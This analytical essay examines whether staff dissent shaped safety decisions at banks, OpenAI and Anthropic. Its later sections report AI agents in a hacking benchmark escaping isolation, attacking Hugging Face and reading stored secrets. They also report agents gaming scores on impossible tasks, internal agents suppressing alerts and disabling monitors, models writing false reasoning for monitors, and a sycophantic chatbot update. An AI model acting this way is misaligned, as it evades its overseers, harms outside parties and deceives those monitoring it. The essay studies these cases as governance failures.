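Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and return on equity during the crisis than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Usual measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly had no link to performance or a negative one. Banks chose their own reporting lines, and cautious banks may have been more likely to choose direct reporting, which could again explain part of the difference. But the result fits the idea that bad news reaches directors more reliably when it doesn't have to go through an executive it might embarrass.

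Landier and colleagues found a similar pattern outside banking. Companies with fewer executives who predated the chief executive performed worse, and their shareholders also did worse after large acquisitions. Acquisitions are a good test because they are often the chief executive's personal project, as a new model may be for a lab's leader. Executives who don't owe their jobs to the chief executive should find it easier to oppose such a project.

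These studies measured who had the standing to object, not whether anyone objected. A well-paid risk officer who reports to the board may still agree with the chief executive about everything. The banks and their shareholders also bore most of the losses. If a lab's model harms mainly outsiders, its directors have less financial reason to listen to objections.

### The risk officer HBOS removed

Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at HBOS, one of Britain's largest banks, until its chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in late 2004. In February 2009, after a rival and the government had rescued the bank, Moore told a parliamentary committee that he had lost his job for warning that HBOS was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of control. His replacement came from sales and, according to Moore, had never worked in risk management. Crosby denied that he had removed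 Moore for raising concerns, but he resigned as deputy chairman of the financial regulator the day after the evidence became public.

HBOS asked KPMG to investigate Moore's claims in 2005, and KPMG did not uphold them. KPMG was also the bank's auditor, so it had a reason not to upset management. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the bank's central risk department was weak by design, which supports Moore's general complaint.

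But the commission also found that HBOS lost the most money on loans to companies, especially in commercial property. Moore's best-known warnings were mainly about how the bank sold products to ordinary customers, although he is often remembered as the man who predicted the collapse. HBOS might have failed even if he had stayed. Still, the bank had replaced its head of regulatory risk with someone from sales, and anyone who later had doubts about the property loans presumably considered that before speaking up.

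## Did internal conflict change OpenAI's decisions?

OpenAI's internal disputes are unusually well documented. Former directors have given interviews, staff have talked to reporters, and witnesses in a lawsuit have given sworn testimony that is now public. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a non-profit, filed the suit in 2024, accusing the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. With these sources, we can often compare what dissenters wanted with what OpenAI did next.

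### The group that left to found Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020. In 2021 he, his sister Daniela and five other former employees founded Anthropic. Several former employees said the group felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Some also said that personal conflicts between Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, played a part.

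In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied the popular story that the group had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to pursue one's own.

None of these accounts names a launch or a training run that the group tried to stop, so we can't check the outcome of any specific decision. Nolan's sources are also unnamed and were recalling events from about six years earlier. OpenAI clearly did lose a group of senior people who wanted more caution, and it gained a competitor in Anthropic. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading in November 2026. Any OpenAI executive who considers delaying a model now has to think about what Anthropic will release in the meantime.

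### The board that dismissed Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive. The four were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. They said in a statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman was back within five days, and of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

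The directors' later explanations were more about trust than any particular model. In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Keach Hagey gave an example in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025. Altman had told the board that a joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one.

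The complaint also came from inside management. Sutskever testified in the Musk lawsuit in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He sent it only to the independent directors because he feared that Altman would otherwise find a way to make the discussions disappear. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever admitted that he had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned.

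The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair. According to the summary of the firm's findings that OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This is compatible with Toner's account. The directors may not have objected to any particular launch, but they could hardly oversee safety decisions if they could not rely on what the chief executive told them about the approvals.

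The staff petition was probably the most effective act of dissent in OpenAI's history, since it overturned a board decision in a few days. It is hard to know what the signatories thought about safety. Many were loyal to Altman, and the board had given them no reason to change their minds. They also had money at stake in an upcoming share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. In Landier and colleagues' theory, staff who can withhold their effort restrain a leader who ignores the evidence. OpenAI's staff used this power to restrain the board on Altman's behalf. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but could not make the dismissal last when nearly the whole workforce opposed it.

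After the review, OpenAI tightened its rules on conflicts of interest and set up a hotline for whistleblowers. In December 2023, it had published its first Preparedness Framework, which let the board reverse leadership's decisions on releases. But the team responsible for the framework had started work before the crisis, so the crisis may not have led to it. There is no public evidence that the crisis stopped or delayed a model.

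### The computing power promised to Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over those four years.

That promise refers to a fixed amount of computing power, which becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company buys more chips. If the total had doubled every year, an amount equal to 20% of it in mid-2023 would have been only 2.5% by mid-2026.

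The team doesn't seem to have received even that. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Leike publicly supported part of this account when he resigned that month, writing that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI has not published how much computing power the team received, so outsiders can't tell how far the company fell short of its promise.

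Sutskever left in the same week as Leike, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into its wider research organisation. Critics took this as proof that the company wasn't serious about safety. The Information agreed they had good reason to be sceptical, since the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman. Altman also sat on the new Safety and Security Committee until that September, when OpenAI made it independent.

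Several safety experts told The Information that separating the Superalignment team from other researchers might have been a mistake, because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Research on faultlines gives this view some support, because the team's members shared a subject, a budget and a set of leaders, and had to compete for chips with colleagues who were building products. Mixing safety researchers with others should make a split less likely, but it also leaves them without a leader whose job is to argue for their share of the chips, which was the subject of the dispute.

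The objectors did not get the decision they wanted. Leike joined Anthropic and Sutskever founded a company of his own.

### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Sutskever announced his departure. It was one of the first models to go through the catastrophic-risk tests that the Preparedness Framework required.

In July the *Washington Post* reported that some safety staff had felt pressured to rush these tests to meet a launch date that the company's leaders had already chosen. One unnamed employee complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Another, from the team that ran the tests, said the company had squeezed them into a single week, which this person thought was enough time to complete them but not the best way to do it. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been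 stressful.

Both sides therefore agree that the testing was hurried but disagree about whether that mattered. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that September, again from unnamed sources, that a later analysis had found the model too persuasive by OpenAI's own standards. OpenAI's published assessment put persuasion just over the line between low and medium risk, and the framework allowed the release of medium-risk models. So, on the published results, more time would not have blocked the launch. The team couldn't have known that beforehand, though, and testing to a fixed deadline is less likely to find something unexpected.

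Lawsuits have since accused OpenAI of rushing more generally. Tech Justice Law Project (2025) alleges, on behalf of a ChatGPT user, that Altman put a rushed release ahead of the safety of vulnerable people. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. OpenAI contests these accusations in court, and they add little to what is known about the tests of May 2024.

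OpenAI had planned to give some customers GPT-4o's new voice mode in June, but postponed it by a month, partly to make the model better at refusing certain requests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Murati repeatedly delayed products, including voice and search, because she thought they weren't ready. As head of the company's technology, she could hold a product back, while the people testing the text version could only complain about its release date.

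### OpenAI's case for releasing models and learning from them

OpenAI has a serious argument against waiting until every objection is settled. Its approach, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release models step by step, watch how people use them, and fix the faults that appear. The company argues that no lab can predict every way people will use or misuse a model, so some dangers only appear after release. Frequent small steps should keep each surprise small. They also give governments and the public time to adjust, whereas a lab that kept its models secret for years would eventually release one with a huge jump in ability.

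The approach doesn't require rushing. OpenAI says it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training finished. It also isn't obvious that OpenAI would learn as much from a longer internal test as from a few days with millions of users.

An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows both the strength and the weakness of this argument. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they expressed delusions or dangerous plans. OpenAI's measurements before the launch and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. People noticed the problem almost immediately after the full release, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

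Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI said it went ahead because the measurements and the feedback from trial users were positive, and it called this the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when nobody could measure them precisely. The testers' objection didn't change the release, but it contributed to the new rule after events had shown that the testers were right.

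Iterative deployment works when a fault is visible and the company can reverse the damage. A flattering chatbot meets both conditions fairly well, although OpenAI could not undo the harm to anyone who had acted on its advice. A model that helped someone start an epidemic would meet neither. People who expect irreversible disasters, as David Robinson did before he resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026, therefore reject a practice that others consider the most careful one available.

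### Adult content and the changes of February 2026

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. He defended the change as treating adults like adults. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president of product policy, opposed it. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, she told colleagues that the feature could harm users and that OpenAI's safeguards could not reliably keep adult material away from teenagers or block material about child abuse.

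The newspaper reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Beiermeister. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

Outsiders can't tell whether she lost her job for opposing the feature, because the evidence about the alleged discrimination is private. An executive who objects to a product can also break workplace rules, and a company can use a genuine complaint as a pretext to remove a critic. But colleagues who knew only that she had opposed the feature and lost her job might well have concluded that objecting would put their own jobs at risk.

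OpenAI postponed the feature, saying in March that it wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users. Later that month the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns. If the report is right, Beiermeister's side prevailed for a time after she left. But investors' objections may have mattered more than those from staff, and OpenAI itself attributed the delay to other priorities.

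In the same month as the news about Beiermeister, the technology newsletter *Platformer* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team. The small team was formed in 2024 to explain the company's mission to staff and the public. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist, and the other members moved to other teams. OpenAI described this as a routine reorganisation. The team did not review models, and no known dispute over a decision led to its end, so its disbanding is weak evidence about how the company treats dissent. Critics noticed the change mainly because the Superalignment team had ended in a similar way.

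### How the agents reached Hugging Face

The most important test of whether OpenAI listened to its staff came in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find a flaw in software and use it to break in. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet, but it let them install software through a service called Artifactory. They used this service first to exchange messages and then to reach the internet.

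In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed the scoring system would also check their method. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check their method, so they gained nothing from the attack.

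A model never meant for release did most of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool.

### Had staff warned about it?

Two employees warned OpenAI's top executives months before the Hugging Face incident that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The newspaper's reporters saw the emails containing the warning. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to a passage quoted in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). The workers, who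 were not authorised to speak publicly, said that the company added no security measures.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). Employees cited in the same article said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made most everyday security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved.

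The emails concerned monitoring, and nothing published from them predicted that agents would escape and attack another company. The employees may have been worried about different tests, because the executives' answer referred to models that OpenAI was preparing for release, while the model behind most of the attack was for internal research only. Still, the weakness they described was the one that mattered. On many training runs, OpenAI used monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not use them on the tests from which the agents escaped.

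Other staff saw signs of trouble without getting as far as a warning. OpenAI's technical report on the incident and its shorter account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give the following sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to agents using the message board and advised that the test need not stop |
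| July 4–5 | The agents' activity made Artifactory fail; investigators found that agents had taken control of it |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed the tests after blocking the known routes |
| July 8 | Agents found new routes to the internet and rebuilt the message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems and connected it to the break-in |

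OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. If so, they restarted the tests without information that some of their colleagues had had for weeks. This resembles the loss of Columbia, where a request for pictures was dropped as it passed through the organisation. The employees' emails, like the objections at Thiokol, reached managers, who overruled them.

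METR's report can't establish who knew what. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at the agents' behaviour from July 7 to 13. Their remit didn't cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

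In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further than either report. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, and tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed. The state also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found.

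In its account, OpenAI confirms there were signs in May and June and accepts that some of them should have led to an earlier response. It does not confirm that leaders understood those signs and chose to ignore them. The emails come closest to showing that, but they concern the lack of monitoring, not the escapes.

### What OpenAI changed after the break-in

After its two-week training pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended, according to a statement quoted in Virtualization Review (2026). It moved staff to security and safety work and built stricter barriers between its agents and the internet. It also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, although The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* attributes this partly to the upcoming Astra model's abilities.

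The monitoring that the two employees had found inadequate became compulsory. OpenAI now has to monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it trains or tests that model with tools. The Next Web puts the extra computing power needed at about 20% for the most capable training runs. That is a lot for a company short of chips, which helps explain why executives in a hurry might have resisted broader monitoring.

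OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have detected the agents' activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This suggests the employees were right to ask for better monitoring. But OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the monitors available in the spring might have done worse.

Under another new rule, when the most serious kind of alert comes in, the staff on duty should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27 they had apparently needed a reason to stop the test and did not think they had one, whereas under this rule they would have needed a reason to continue. By contrast, the engineers before the Challenger launch were expected to show that launching was unsafe.

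OpenAI also promised clearer rules on when staff must pass on a concern, which teams have to respond, and who can stop a run or restart it. These rules should help people like the team that noticed the message board in May. They would do less for the two employees who wrote to the executives, because the executives had the power to act and reportedly replied that the schedule came first. OpenAI's published plan doesn't cover what happens when a senior executive rejects a warning.

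The new monitoring has had problems. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That month, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed said they feared it would go back on a recent safety commitment, but OpenAI denied this (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). By late November, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were complaining that new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of an Axios story (*OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, 2026).

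### How often dissent made a difference

Leaving out the Mission Alignment team, where no dispute over a decision is known, these episodes contain eight disagreements whose outcomes we can compare.

| Disagreement | Result |
|---|---|
| Founders of Anthropic, 2020–21 | Only changed who worked at OpenAI |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Changed the chief executive for five days, then the board |
| Computing power for Superalignment, 2023–24 | Only changed who worked at OpenAI, and where the team sat |
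| Testing time for GPT-4o, 2024 | No change to the launch |
| GPT-4o's voice mode, 2024 | Delayed by about a month |
| Flattering update to GPT-4o, 2025 | Launched anyway; withdrawn and rules changed after users complained |
| Adult content, 2025–26 | Delayed, then reportedly shelved |
| Monitoring of tests, 2026 | No change until the break-in; then compulsory |

Dissent coincided with a delay in two of the eight cases. In two others, OpenAI adopted roughly what the objectors had wanted, but only after a failure. Two disputes ended with people leaving, one had no visible effect on the launch, and the board's decision to remove Altman was reversed within a week. None of the eight is a clear case of staff without the power to hold back a product changing a safety decision before something went wrong.

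People with influence supported both delays. Murati could postpone the voice mode herself, and investors reportedly shared the worries about adult content. The testers of GPT-4o and the employees who asked for better monitoring could only advise. Eight cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they exclude every dispute that colleagues settled quietly.

We also can't tell much from the table about how often the objectors were right. Later events made this fairly clear in only two cases, the flattering update and the lack of monitoring, and in both the objectors had identified a real fault. But we know about those two objections largely because the faults caused trouble.

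## Do labs with more internal concern about safety behave more safely?

The people who objected at OpenAI mostly lacked the power to hold a model back. Some of them left and founded Anthropic, which people with the same worry have run from the beginning. If safety decisions are better when worried people make them, Anthropic's should be better than its rivals'. But colleagues who share a worry may also share mistakes, and in the hidden-profile experiments, groups that agreed from the start rarely found their mistakes.

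### The first Claude

Anthropic finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022. It kept the model for internal safety tests instead of releasing it, partly because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared that a release would set off a race between companies. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Amodei later told *TIME* that holding it back was probably right, but not clearly so.

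Anthropic's leaders shared the worry behind the decision to delay Claude's release, so nobody had to force it on them. OpenAI's internal critics rarely had that advantage. But published accounts don't name anyone who argued for releasing Claude, so we can't tell whether there was a real debate. By waiting, Anthropic also probably lost its best chance to lead the chatbot market, and gave the world a few extra months at most.

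### A junior employee's doubts

Ivan Vendrov joined Anthropic that autumn, when about forty people worked in its office. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes a company that chose its staff partly for their values. A recruiter asked whether he would pledge to give away two-thirds of his shares, and he wasn't sure whether the job offer depended on his answer. At one lunch, someone said they were all there because they worried about existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future). A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool, and after an awkward pause the subject changed.

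By November, Vendrov doubted that the company's main line of safety research would work on much more capable models. He found the leaders "very responsive to criticism", and he doesn't describe anyone punishing him for disagreeing. But he couldn't win any arguments, so he decided he needed better evidence and suppressed his doubts. When he told his manager that he wasn't getting to work on projects he believed in, the manager suggested he work longer hours to fit them in.

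Even a company that welcomes criticism can fail to hear some of it. Vendrov assumed that a doubt he couldn't prove was not worth pressing. Engineers faced a similar burden of proof before the Challenger launch, when they ended up having to prove that the boosters would fail. Clever colleagues who share a goal may make this worse, because they have a good answer to every objection and the person objecting has no reason to suspect their motives. Vendrov's doubt was at least reasonable, since in 2026 METR still attributed the low risk of Anthropic's models much more to their limited abilities than to their training.

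Vendrov was in a junior role, wrote from memory more than three years later, and warns that he remembers the emotional moments best. Anthropic has also changed a great deal and now has more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to preserve its concern for safety as it grew. Anthropic says it remains true to its original vision. New staff who don't share the founders' worry might ask questions that the early team never did, or they might care less about the answers.

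### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was built on if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic also committed to pausing development if the safeguards weren't ready, as GovAI notes. It dropped that commitment in version 3 of the policy, in February 2026.

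Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its test results were no longer conclusive. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't show that the risk was low. Longer laboratory trials didn't show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for later models alone. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", in an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

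Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, argued for the change inside the company. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not there when Anthropic made the original commitments. In a sense he was the dissenter, because he told his colleagues that one of their best-known safety rules was a mistake. He won, and the policy became less strict. Dissent can therefore loosen a lab's safety rules, although discussions of it tend to assume that it always pushes towards caution. A lab that encourages people to question its assumptions will also hear from those who think its safety rules do more harm than good.

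Karnofsky's best argument was that requiring an automatic pause discouraged honest risk assessment. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might reach the policy's higher danger levels within about two years, and he saw no way to have the required protections ready by then without a pause that could last for years. Everyone involved in assessing a model would therefore have a strong reason to conclude that it had not reached the threshold. Karnofsky thought this was already distorting the company's judgement of risk. Staff can report a worrying result more freely if it no longer triggers an automatic pause.

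That is plausible, but a result that has no automatic consequence is also easier for leaders to ignore. Karnofsky wrote that there had been a fair amount of discussion, particularly within the company, about the related question of whether the new system would be as powerful as the old one. This is one of the few public signs of disagreement over safety policy inside Anthropic, though he did not say who objected or whether the objections changed anything.

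Some outside critics felt betrayed. One said employees had described the policy as a binding commitment more than a dozen times, and others said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky agreed there was probably some truth in this but said he had seen few specific examples. If the critics are right, many employees sincerely believed in a promise that their leaders could drop whenever they came to think it was unwise.

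In place of the promise, Anthropic publishes safety goals and reports its progress towards them. One goal was to build an internal system that could match all the outsiders it pays to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company did this on October 6, almost three months early. That is useful work, but Anthropic deliberately chose goals it thought it could reach, and it judges for itself whether it has reached them. It has also given outsiders a little more say. Anthropic says the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve its choice of external reviewers since April 2026.

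### Six weeks without a pledge

Anthropic delayed its next frontier model even though it had dropped its commitment to pause nine months earlier. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was not a response to any particular incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and do more to prevent misalignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to projects that include alignment.

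Shortly before this delay, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters weren't good enough, and had limited its staff's use of one model while it improved monitoring. It will also try waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to help train later ones. Amodei said the January date could slip again if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

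These decisions are good evidence against the most cynical reading of version 3, that Anthropic dropped its promise because it would never stop for anything. Karnofsky had argued that the company could still pause without being bound to, and it did. But six weeks is short compared with the years he thought the old rules might have required. The people who will decide in January whether the progress is good enough also want to train the model.

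It is unclear whether dissent contributed to the delay. Amodei had changed his mind by September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that safety work needed time to keep up and that companies had to slow down. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over safety that month, after a summer in which several companies' models had escaped from their tests. Any of these could have influenced the decision, and so could arguments that nobody outside the company has heard. At OpenAI, the two delays that followed objections both had support from influential people. Anthropic's chief executive was himself worried, which made a delay easier to get but also made it depend heavily on one person's beliefs.

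### A dispute over what to do with models that nobody has released

By late November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen unnamed sources. The sources said that the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote down a false version of it for the people monitoring them.

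The employees disagreed about what to do next. Some thought researchers could solve the problem. Others wanted to keep the best models inside the companies and sell access only to particular products built on them. Still others thought the companies should stop training new models.

Keeping a model inside the company would prevent some harm, especially misuse by criminals. But a model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was expensive. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

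Several employees of frontier labs also told Mills that their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first. Mills doesn't say how many worked at each company. If many were at Anthropic, the founders' concern about safety has not prevented a gap between leaders and staff, but if nearly all were at OpenAI, that concern may have prevented one. The report shows only that similar arguments were going on at both labs, despite their different histories. Unhappy employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter, so we can't infer what most staff think from two dozen sources.

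The report makes it hard to believe that shared concern has replaced disagreement at Anthropic. People who agree that a model is dangerous can still disagree about whether to fix it, contain it or stop building its successor. Arguing about this may be more useful than arguing about whether the danger exists, because every side has a reason to look at the test results.

### Does Anthropic have to lead?

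In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) argues that Anthropic's staff rarely question their shared belief that the company is more likely than its competitors to do good. Zarkesh thinks this belief gives them an unselfish reason to keep Anthropic ahead, which makes it easier to justify giving up a safety principle that would slow the company down. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case for a decision had to be if it risked letting Anthropic fall behind. Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, later led a team that built research tools, and quit about three months before publishing the letter.

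As evidence, Zarkesh describes how the company's strategy changed. At first it wasn't sure it should make models more capable at all. Then it planned to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. Eventually it came to see progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable. Zarkesh also cites two other changes and blames competition for both. Anthropic ended its promise to pause, and it reversed a decision to stop letting customers pay to have no record kept of what they do with Claude.

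Whether Anthropic makes catastrophe less likely by racing depends on how much safer it is than its rivals. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% if Anthropic is the first to build extremely capable AI and 10% if a rival is, and that racing raises Anthropic's chance of being first from 30% to 50%. Racing then lowers the overall risk from 8.5% to 7.5%, so it is the safer choice as long as the extra speed adds less than one percentage point of risk. But if the chance of catastrophe under a rival is really 6%, racing lowers the overall risk by only 0.2 points, and it becomes a mistake if the extra speed adds more risk than that.

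These numbers are invented, but the real decision has the same weakness. Anthropic's staff can argue carefully about every test of their own models and still be wrong about whether to race, if they all think too badly of their competitors. They also know much less about their competitors' safety work than about their own. Zarkesh thinks they have a motive to think badly of competitors, because the better OpenAI looks, the harder it is to justify Anthropic's speed. People who took the job to do good would find it especially painful to conclude that they had made things worse. Zarkesh reports feeling this but not fully recognising it until after leaving.

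This criticism is serious, but it could be made of almost anyone. People who quit a job also have a reason to believe they were right to quit, and Zarkesh spent the months after quitting talking to employees of other labs and people in AI safety, many of whom already had doubts about Anthropic. A convenient belief can also be true. Rivals may really be more reckless, and if so, Anthropic's staff are right to worry about falling behind them.

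A better test is whether Anthropic ever gives up part of its lead. Zarkesh says it has, and gives the company much credit for delaying its next model, moving researchers to safety work and letting in outside evaluators. The disagreement is over how much it would take for the company to do more.

Zarkesh also worried that Anthropic would find reasonable objections to any joint slowdown that might make it lose its position. An early test came within days. OpenAI had published figures on how well its models predict text, a closely guarded measure of progress, and proposed that labs use such figures to set limits. On December 4 Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Publishing the figures was more cooperative than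 Zarkesh had feared. Anthropic's objections could be self-serving, but Zarkesh had also called the measure only a very rough guide to how much harm a model can cause.

### Amodei's answer to his critics

Amodei replied to similar criticism in October, a month before Zarkesh's letter. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety, had listed nine things that seemed to contradict Anthropic's image, including enormous deals for computing power, the end of the promise to pause, and a draft bill that would have overridden some state safety laws. In his reply, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei welcomed the scrutiny and admitted that some of the examples were mistakes. He considered the first four items ordinary business decisions, made before he called for the industry to slow down, and defended the changes to the safety policy as necessary for flexibility.

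He then gave his own list of things that had cost Anthropic money or political support. They included backing a California safety law, delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and a conflict with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were real, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did.

Amodei replied mainly with his theory of the "race to the top", in which competitors copy a responsible practice once a company shows that it works. He said he had learned repeatedly that this works far better when the company is at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains that when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies become much more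 interested in the practice.

There is some evidence that labs copy each other's good safety practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly like Anthropic's within months of its first one. They might have done so anyway, since researchers outside the labs were promoting such frameworks at the time. If labs do copy each other, they may also copy a decision to drop a safety promise.

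The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks Anthropic never sacrifices anything for safety, but a weaker one to Zarkesh, because it relies on the belief that Zarkesh wants the company to question. One of Calvin's nine items was Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better, but he still thinks that leading matters. In the November essay he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that the race to the top works to some extent even for a company that isn't leading. If so, the case for staying ahead depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling slightly behind, and nobody has published an estimate of that.

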